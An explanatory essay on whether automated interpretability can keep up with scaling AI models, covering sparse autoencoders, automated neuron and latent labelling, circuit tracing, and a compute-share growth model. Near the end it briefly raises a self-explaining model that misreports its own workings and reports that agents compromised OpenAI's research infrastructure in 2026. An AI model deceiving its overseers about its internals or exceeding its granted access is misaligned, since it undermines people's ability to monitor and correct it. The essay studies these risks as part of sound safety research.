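# Can Automated Interpretability Keep Pace with the Growing Complexity of AI Models?

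## What is being explained, and who does the explaining

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally, as opposed to how it behaves. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but what it learns is spread over billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can understand just by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to explain the network's computation in terms a person can follow. They used to do this by hand, a few components at a time. AI models now do much of the work, which is called automated interpretability.

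A more capable AI model should make a better explainer (the model or system that produces the explanation). It may also make a harder subject model (the model under study), because it has learned more, and some of what it has learned may have no ready description in human terms. Whether automated interpretability can keep pace depends on which effect is larger. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models scale.

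### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one list of numbers per token, often several thousand numbers long. That list is an activation. Each layer updates it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their output to what was already there:

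$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a prediction of the next token. Whatever the model has worked out about a passage by the tenth layer is somewhere in those lists, but the numbers come without labels.

Language models mostly can't be explained by finding what makes each neuron (a single unit of the network) respond, although this is the natural place to start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix that no sensible one-line description covers.

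Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a language, a topic or a type of bug. "Direction" has its geometric meaning here. Treat an activation of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A feature is then an arrow in that space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation lies along the arrow. The best-known illustration comes from older work on word representations, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". On this picture an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$:

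$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

To understand the activation is to know which directions are in the sum and what they stand for.

Treating each concept as a single direction is an approximation. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models store some concepts as curved surfaces, or spread them over several interacting subspaces, which no single direction captures. A feature also doesn't have to match anything people have a word for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If it turned out to rely on a chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand, that structure should presumably still count as a feature.

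A network layer can apparently represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could hold only one feature per dimension. In superposition, the features overlap instead. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

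Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along either neighbour gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ instead of zero. The network can remove an error of that size by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero. But if the features on either side of a third are both fully on, their sum points exactly along the third direction. The reading is then 0.62 for the feature that is off and 0.19 for each of the two that are on, so the network gets the wrong answer. Superposition is useful only because features are on so rarely that this seldom happens.

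The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so an activation of a few thousand numbers could in principle carry far more than a few thousand features. As a result, nobody can tell from a network's size how much there is to explain. Superposition is also still a hypothesis about large language models, though a well-supported one. Neurons with several unrelated meanings don't prove it by themselves. Bricken and colleagues still found such neurons in networks trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time, which leaves no room for superposition.

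### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few features from a very long list, the job is to recover the list. The general method is dictionary learning, and its main example is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations from one place in the subject model. It works like this:

1. Researchers run the subject model over a large body of text and save the activation $x$ at the chosen layer for every token.
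2. An *encoder* multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero: $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The output $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. Each of its entries is a latent.
3. For any one token, almost all the latents are zero. The few that are not are the active ones.
4. Each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. A *decoder* adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their strengths: $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$.
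5. The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. What the dictionary fails to reproduce is the unexplained residual.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term punishes bad reconstructions. The second charges for every active latent in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price. What one would really like to charge for is the number of active latents, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The substitute has a loophole, since an SAE could shrink all its latents and lengthen their directions to compensate, so designers typically fix the length of each direction at one. It also has a side effect: the penalty pulls strengths down even when a feature is plainly present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024),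 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid both problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each token.

The standard score for an SAE is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and the sums run over a set of test tokens. An SAE scores 1 if its reconstruction is perfect, 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average, and below 0 if it does worse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the FVE was at least 0.65, so up to 35% of the variance was left unexplained.

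A high FVE can also be misleading. In some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, so an SAE can score almost perfectly by reproducing little besides that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, where SAEs with an FVE of 99.96% left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Those directions hold only about a thousandth of the total variance, so the error barely affects the score. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, yet explain nothing.

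A latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and it may or may not match a real feature of the subject model. Barez and colleagues collect some of the ways latents fail to match features. Researchers who train the same SAE twice from different random starting points often find that fewer than half the latents appear in both. Sometimes a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words that start with S might not fire on "short" because a separate "short" latent fires instead. Anyone who used the first latent as a detector would miss the word without knowing it.

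### Labelling latents and tracing circuits

Training an SAE produces a long list of unlabeled directions, or latents. The usual way to label them is to guess a description of each one and then test it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of this method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the subject models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the tokens on which it had fired highlighted, and asked for a short description. One latent had fired on phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "circle back", and the explainer described it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with the sense of a return or reversal.

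A scorer model gets the label and other snippets, and has to sort the snippets that make the latent fire from those that don't. If the label is good, the scorer can do this. In a finer-grained version, the scorer sees snippets with individual tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In an older test, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token, and the predictions are correlated with the real values. OpenAI researchers introduced this test in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

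A label can score well on such tests and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "fires on the word stop" scores high under the 2023 test because it covers every case where the feature fires, and the test puts too little weight on cases where it doesn't. Counterexamples picked at random would probably not expose the mistake either, since hardly any would contain the word "stop". Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

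The label also depends on which snippets the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest examples tends to write a crisp label that misses the weaker uses, while examples from across the whole range can produce a label too broad to be useful. Some latents are easier to understand by their effects than by their triggers. One in Gemma 2 9B had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but switching it on made the model produce words related to reputation. This difference matters for whether automated interpretability can keep pace. Paulo and colleagues note that to describe what triggers a latent, an explainer has to approximate the computation the subject model performed to activate it, which may be difficult when the subject is highly capable and the task is hard. Even then, the latent's effect on the output might stay simple.

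Newer systems repeat the guess and the test in a loop. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing descriptions of a feature and write prompts to tell them apart. This produced better descriptions than a single pass did.

A label describes what a latent responds to, but not how the model gets from one latent to the next and then to an answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to map those steps. Its main tool is the transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents stand in for a computing step and not just a stored state. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers trained transcoders whose latents can write to all later layers, then built a "replacement model" by substituting them for the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. For a given prompt,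 they freeze the attention patterns, add back the transcoders' errors as explicit terms, and calculate how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output. The result is a graph from the input tokens to the prediction, with latents as nodes. The error terms matter a lot. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoder reconstructions fully replaced the original MLP outputs, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's internal steps.

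### Why the explainers are models

A person could do the labelling by reading 40 snippets for each latent and writing a description, and the result might well be better than an AI's. But there are too many latents for this to be practical. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 34 million, of which about 12 million fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. At five minutes each, labelling those 12 million would take a person a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, and would cover one layer of one mid-sized model from March 2024. OpenAI's SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 had 16 million latents.

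Experts already delegate at much smaller scales. In the case studies for *DECODE* (2026), a tool for finding faults in automated labels, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on one SAE with 16,384 latents. They inspected a selection by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. *SAEExplainer* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as describing candidate features accurately rather than finding them, now that researchers have publicly released millions.

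If people can't do this, models have to. The hope that they can do it rests on a bootstrapping argument, in which each generation of AI can help explain its own generation or the next, so understanding should grow along with capability. Templeton and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2024, when they found that models had become better at rating how well a text matched a proposed description.

The published pipelines mostly test an easier version of the claim, though. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, labelled latents from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. A large model's success at explaining a small one is weak evidence that a model can explain its equal, and the strongest model has no stronger one to explain it. Researchers disagree about the bootstrapping argument. Some expect the explainers' gains to carry over to each new generation of subjects, so that interpretation gets easier as AI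 improves. Others think the amount to explain will grow faster than the ability to explain it. Still others doubt that anyone needs the full explanation, because a few well-chosen facts about a model's internals might be enough to keep it safe.

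## What keeping pace would mean

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, wrote in April 2025 of a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models. Who is ahead in that race depends on what one measures. There are at least four candidates:

- Coverage is the fraction of the subject model that someone has explained.
- Compute share is the computation spent on interpreting a model, divided by the computation spent on training it.
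- Delay is the time between the end of training and the arrival of the explanation.
- Depth is whether explanations reach abstract plans and goals, or stop at topics and syntax.

### How the measures come apart

Coverage is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many features a model has in total. Amodei says over 30 million features have been found in Claude 3 Sonnet and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. That would put coverage at 3% at most, or nearer 1% counting only the 12 million latents that fired in testing. Templeton and colleagues, who built the dictionary of features, call it incomplete and give no total. As evidence of the gap, they report that Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

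A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain almost all the variance in a model's activations while missing directions that carry little variance. A model's plan to deceive someone might lie along one of those directions, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) can't substitute for a coverage score.

A lab could also increase coverage by using an unsustainable amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training it had, so the compute share would be well above 1. If a lab instead trained a dictionary of the same size for every new model, its compute share would fall each time, and its coverage probably would too.

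Delay is a separate problem. The public was already using Sonnet when Anthropic published its map of the model's middle layer, so however little the map cost, it came too late to inform the decision to release. In 2025, Amodei worried mostly about delay. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but thought extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal at the time was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A lab could meet that goal with very low coverage if a small set of features revealed most of the problems.

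Depth has no agreed scale, but some findings are clearly deeper than others. Anthropic's circuit tracing showed a model planning ahead for a rhyme while writing a poem, which is a deeper finding than a latent for poetry. But Anthropic also reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, so researchers had some depth with very little coverage. Conversely, a dictionary might cover 95% of what goes on in a model, all of it names, grammar and subject matter, and lack the one latent that represents a goal.

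### A growth model for the compute share

The compute share is the easiest of the four to reason about because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute. The growth model below uses round numbers as exponents to show how the arithmetic works, and is not a forecast.

Let $C$ be the compute used to train a model. Suppose the number of items to explain grows as $C^a$, where an item might be a latent or a circuit, and the cost of explaining one item grows as $C^b$. Multiplying the two gives the cost of interpretation, and dividing by $C$ gives the compute share:

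$$\text{compute share} \propto \frac{C^{a} \times C^{b}}{C} = C^{\,a+b-1}$$

If $a + b = 1$, the compute share stays the same however large models get. If $a + b < 1$, the share shrinks as models grow, and if $a + b > 1$, it grows without limit, so beyond some size explaining a model takes more compute than training it.

The value of $b$ depends on the explainer. Suppose each new model labels its own latents. The computation needed to run a model on one token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, $P$. If the explainer reads the same amount of text for every latent, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the computation per label also grows roughly in proportion to $P$, so $b$ depends on how fast $P$ grows with training compute.

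Training compute $C$ is approximately $6PD$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same approximation. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model, to train on more data, or both. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to find the best split, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in proportion. Then $C$ grows as $P^2$, and $P$ grows as the square root of $C$. Their three ways of estimating the exponent gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so $b$ is about 0.5 when a model serves as its own explainer.

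This holds only under certain conditions. Earlier advice, which Hoffmann and colleagues set out to correct, was to use 5.5 times more parameters for ten times more compute, which would make $b$ about 0.74. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that parameters and data should grow at the same rate only if the loss, the model's prediction error, falls with the same exponent in each. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition with a different formula for the loss. At the largest scales, the best ratio of data to parameters under that formula differs from the ratio under the standard one by a factor of 100. However, *Skaling* notes that developers of frontier models typically keep this ratio fixed. Doing so produces the square-root rule, whether or not the ratio is the best one.

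The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) lists sparse models and mixture-of-experts models among those that often depart from the standard scaling laws. These models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the compute needed to run them depends on how many parameters are active. An explainer that uses more reasoning tokens on each latent as it gets more capable would instead raise $b$ above 0.5.

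If a fixed explainer is good enough, $b$ is 0 for labelling. A lab could keep using the same 70-billion-parameter model to label the latents of ever larger subjects, with the same compute per label. But someone still has to run the subject model over enough text to see where each latent fires. Templeton and colleagues expected the text needed to train a dictionary to grow in proportion to the number of features, since rare features appear in little of the text. Each token also takes more compute to process in a larger subject. This step therefore has a $b$ of about 0.5 even with a fixed explainer.

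There is less evidence about $a$. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason to expect about 0.5. It hypothesizes that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones that are useful most often. If every chunk takes up the same number of parameters, the number of chunks grows in proportion to $P$, and so as the square root of $C$. If training data are the limit instead, a model learns a chunk only after seeing enough examples of it, and the number of chunks grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent at which loss falls with model size. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 in a family of open models, which makes $a$ about 0.46.

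The hypothesis worked well on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, which networks learned abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. The evidence from real language models was tentative, and most tokens seemed to draw on several chunks at once. An estimate that Sengupta and colleagues cite, of about 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter, also suggests that the number of items grows with $P$. But a chunk of knowledge isn't a latent, and a larger model may combine its chunks in more ways, so $a$ could be higher. Researchers could estimate $a$ by measuring how much larger a dictionary has to be to reconstruct a larger model's activations equally well.

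### What 100 times more compute does

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 100 times more compute than the last one. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, there are 10 times more items to explain, and each takes 10 times more compute. Interpretation then takes 100 times more compute, as training does, so the share is unchanged. If $a = 0.8$ and $b$ is still 0.5, there are about 40 times more items, interpretation takes about 400 times more compute, and the share rises about fourfold.

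Explaining the items one by one may not be enough if their interactions matter. If someone has to check every pair, 10 times as many items means about 100 times as many pairs. Each pair also takes 10 times as much work to check, so the total work rises about 1,000-fold and the share rises about tenfold.

| Items to explain | Explainer | $a$ | $b$ | Compute share after 100 times more training compute |
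|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | The model itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unchanged |
| Single items | Fixed | 0.5 | 0 | One tenth |
| Single items, growing faster | The model itself | 0.8 | 0.5 | About 4 times higher |
| Single items, growing faster | Fixed | 0.8 | 0 | About 0.4 times as high |
| All pairs | The model itself | 1 | 0.5 | 10 times higher |
| All pairs | Fixed | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |

Checking all pairs is close to a worst case. The 12 million live latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary make about 72 trillion pairs. But fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so they formed fewer than 45,000 pairs, and many of the 72 trillion pairs are probably never active together. Circuit tracing examines far fewer pairs because it follows only the latents active on one prompt.

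The starting share of compute matters as much as the exponent. If interpretation takes 1% of training compute today, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, it reaches 100% only after training compute has grown nearly 5 million times. If it takes 30% today, growth of about 55 times is enough. Depending on its starting share, a lab that breaks the $a + b \leq 1$ condition can go a long time without noticing or run into trouble within a model generation or two.

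### The steps people still do

A lab can buy more compute more easily than it can hire more interpretability researchers. If AI does a fraction $p$ of a job and does it $s$ times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. Even if $s$ is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. If people still do a tenth of the work, the job can go at most ten times faster.

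In Anthropic's account of its circuit tracing, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If the computation took one hour and the person's reading of the circuits took three, even infinitely fast machines would cut the total from four hours to three, so any large gain would have to come from automating the reading.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same idea to AI-assisted work in general. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some of them novel, meaning that an AI agent can't guess what the person wants. Someone has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct the errors and divide up the work, and Liang assumes that the effort for each of these grows in proportion to the task. Better agents lower the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations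 with 30% novelty, a much more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the effort of specifying one novel decision, but total effort still grew linearly with the length of the task.

The simulations don't test the theory because they rely on its assumptions. Liang acknowledges this and thinks the straight line is most likely to fail when agents learn during a task.

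In interpretability, human work that grew in proportion to the number of labels would become a serious burden. Checking 1% of the labels for those 12 million latents, at five minutes each, would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. With 100 times more training compute, checking 1% would take 50 years if $a = 0.5$ and about 200 if $a = 0.8$.

The number of labels people have to check doesn't always grow with the total. A random sample of around 1,000 is enough to estimate the proportion that are right to within about three percentage points, whether there are 12 million labels or 12 billion. But sampling doesn't help find a single latent that stands for a hidden goal, because a sample of 1,000 out of 12 million would almost certainly miss it.

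OpenAI's figures on its own research show how much human work AI research still requires, and interpretability agents depend on many of the same abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. According to a newer figure from November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If all tasks were equally long and the other 54% still went at human speed, the work overall could go at most 1.9 times faster. This estimate leaves out the time agents save on tasks they can't finish alone, but it may be too high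 because researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

Amdahl's law limits how fast a fixed job can go, so it limits delay more than coverage. A lab with a month between the end of training and release could use faster agents to label ten times more latents in that month, which would raise coverage even if the people at the end of the process took as long as before.

Some of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order, so adding people can't remove it. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Similarly, interpretability researchers can't label latents before an SAE has finished training, or design a follow-up experiment before they have the first result. They could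 save some time by starting on a partly trained version of the subject model, but they would then have to check that their findings still held for the finished one.

### What the growth model leaves out

In the growth model, an item counts as explained once someone has generated an explanation of it, regardless of the explanation's quality. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture what the subject model computes. If explanations got worse as subject models grew, a lab could hold its compute share at 1% for years and understand each generation of models less well than the last.

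The formula also has no term for new methods. A method that uses less compute but leaves the exponents unchanged only postpones the problem, though perhaps for a long time. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, a one-time tenfold reduction offsets the growth of the share until training compute has risen about 2,000 times. A method that lowers an exponent would help much more.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into training, may have found something of this kind. It labels the training data with more than 33,000 human-understandable concepts. A module just before the output must then express each activation as a sum of known concepts, concepts the model learns on its own, and a remainder. The company trained models this way over a thousandfold range of compute, and all four of its measures improved with scale. For example, larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately,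 and more of each prediction passed through the concepts instead of the remainder. The accompanying paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that the method has only a small effect on how capability scales.

These results go against the expectation that bigger models must be harder to interpret, but only for models trained this way. The largest had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The measures also assess how well the module handles concepts, and the remainder could still hold something important when scores are high. None of the measures tests for plans or goals.

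The growth model also assumes that the explainer is honest. This is a serious assumption when a model explains itself, because a deceptive model could misreport its own workings. A fixed, older explainer is cheaper to run and may be easier to trust, but it may also be too weak to understand the model it is explaining. The worry about trust has some practical basis. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If people or other models have to check the explainer's work, the checking adds work that grows with its own exponent.

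People who disagree about whether interpretability can keep up are often arguing about different quantities. Supporters of the bootstrapping argument mostly claim that the explainer's explanations get better with each generation, at a cost per item that stays affordable, which is a claim about $b$ and about quality. People who expect complexity to outpace interpretability tend to argue about $a$, about interactions between items, and about depth, since a model's most important plans may be the hardest to put into human terms. Amodei's race is about delay, and people who stress human judgment are arguing about $p$.

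Some people reject coverage as the target because they think a few well-chosen facts are enough. If safety requires answers to a fixed list of questions about each model, then $a$ is 0. In that case, 100 times more training compute would cut the compute share to a tenth of its previous value, even if each model were its own explainer. The dispute is over whether anyone can write the right list and whether it would have to grow as models become more capable.

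## The case that interpretation scales with capability

In 2023 Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed him about the plan. His answers, together with what OpenAI was publishing at the time, give the bootstrapping argument in four steps:

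1. Interpretive work is labour, and AI can supply it. A method has to work on individual neurons, so as not to miss details, and also on the entire model, because everything in a model is highly connected. Leike thought this needed automation. To recruit more AI, he said, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs".
2. Explainers improve as models improve. OpenAI expected more intelligent models to find better explanations, so its method would scale "with the pace of AI development".
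3. AI can check the results. Leike holds that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, and for explanations of neurons a language model can do the evaluating.
4. Understanding therefore rises with capability. The first automated researchers would work out how to align the next version of themselves, which would bring more brain power to the next round.

If explainers improve and the checking works, people should be able to understand GPT-2 better in 2026 than in 2023. But understanding each year's newest model equally well requires explainers to improve at least as fast as the models get harder to explain.

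Leike did address a related worry, that the same AI labour can make models more capable. He answered that alignment gains more than capabilities research when both automate the same tasks, because it is a much smaller field. Whether it does depends on whether AI multiplies each person's output or adds workers. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times more productive, alignment research still gets a tenth as much work as capabilities research. If each field instead gets the equivalent of 10,000 extra workers, alignment gets about 92% as much. So Leike's answer requires labs to split their AI workers far more evenly than they split their staff. OpenAI had committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the superalignment effort.

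### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried the idea on a whole model. The ten OpenAI researchers, Leike among them, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and then grade the explanations. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

1. Explain. They ran GPT-2 XL over a large set of 64-token text excerpts and picked out five on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 saw these, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
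2. Simulate. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token.
3. Score. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

A correlation can't show whether the simulation's errors matter to the model. For that the researchers had a more direct test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed:

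$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions when the simulation replaces the neuron}}{\text{change in predictions when the neuron's average replaces it}}$$

As with FVE, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university class, that this test takes too much compute for routine use, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute. The team also checked that people preferred the high-scoring explanations, because GPT-4 might have been scoring well with wording that helped the simulator but meant nothing to people.

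Most of the explanations were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15. At that correlation, the simulated activations account for about 2% of the variation in the real ones. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons (under 1% of the total) with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores fell in later layers. Explanations written by human contractors were better than GPT-4's.

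Encouragingly, the average score rose with the explainer's capability, so a model more capable than GPT-4 would presumably score higher. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when the researchers trained subject models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output.

Some causes of the low average had nothing to do with the explainer. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no good short description, however capable the explainer. The simulator was also worse than people at its job, so some good explanations probably scored too low.

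The largest reported gain came from changing the unit GPT-4 explained. The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147. The researchers started from random directions in that layer, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. These directions averaged 0.718 on a version of the score that includes the neuron's strongest examples. Some of this gain was guaranteed, because the procedure searches for directions that are easy to explain, and GPT-2 may not use them. Still, Atkinson and Feucht describe the gain from larger explainers as slow, so changing the unit raised scores far more here than improving the explainer did.

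People made that choice, which complicates the claim that understanding comes with capability. Leike himself told Filan that finding a better unit may well be much harder than scaling up, though he thought interpretability needed both. Dan Mossing, another of the 2023 researchers, has since switched to SAE latents, which he and Dupre la Tour use in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). That paper builds on earlier work in which OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after a harmful round of training and looked only at the latents that had changed most.

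### When the explainer has no head start

GPT-4 is thought to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model it was explaining.

What happens between equals depends on two rates. Suppose the average score rises by $g$ each time the explainer grows tenfold and falls by $l$ each time the subject grows tenfold. If both grow tenfold from one generation to the next, the score changes by

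$$\Delta\,\text{score} = g - l$$

so explanations hold up only if $g \geq l$. A permanent head start doesn't alter this condition. An explainer that is always 1,000 times larger than its subject begins with a higher score, but the score still changes by $g - l$ per generation.

Bills and colleagues varied the sizes of the explainer and the subject. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores improve slowly as the explainer grows but "plummet" as the subject grows. For neurons, this experiment suggests that $l$ was larger than $g$, the opposite of what the bootstrapping argument requires. OpenAI also reported that the technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

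A better unit might make $l$ much smaller. Explaining one unit may take only a fixed level of ability, so a larger model would have more units to explain, but each would be about as hard as before. An explainer that has worked through the lower layers could treat them as building blocks for the layers above. But a more capable model may use more sophisticated algorithms, and an explainer that can't follow the whole algorithm may not get far by looking at its pieces one at a time. People argued both sides when the 2023 paper came out, and neither side had much data.

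Later projects have at least shown that the explainer need not be a thousand times larger than its subject. When Paulo and colleagues labelled SAE latents in 2024, their explainer was only about eight times larger than its subjects. Another project described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Its descriptions averaged 0.61 on its own automated metric, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. That is progress since 2023, when people still wrote better explanations. But an 8-billion-parameter model is an easy subject by current standards, and neither project measured how scores change when explainer and subject grow together.

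### What the scores measure

The bootstrapping argument also depends on the scores being right, since nobody can read all 307,200 explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. It treated each explanation as a prediction that the neuron fires on text fitting the description and on nothing else. To test this, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that fit the description, and a search through a large corpus found text that made the neuron fire.

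When an explanation predicted that the neuron would fire, the neuron fired 64% of the time. For example, one explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron fired on 1959 and not on 2003. The explanations also covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. GPT-4's scores did not help tell the better explanations from the worse ones (the correlation was −0.1). This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

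Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the same weakness that lets the label "fires on the word stop" score well: random excerpts rarely expose a description that is too broad. The 2023 score used only five random excerpts per neuron, alongside five on which the neuron fired strongly. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $n$ of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

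$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the scorer would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time, so an explanation that is wrong about half the text it covers could get a perfect score.

They also tested whether the neurons behaved as the explanations implied. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from one prompt into another, such as "The year after 2023 is", should change the model's answer to match. They found little or no effect. This may be partly because neurons are a poor unit of analysis, but anyone using these labels to edit or monitor a model would still be working with the wrong parts.

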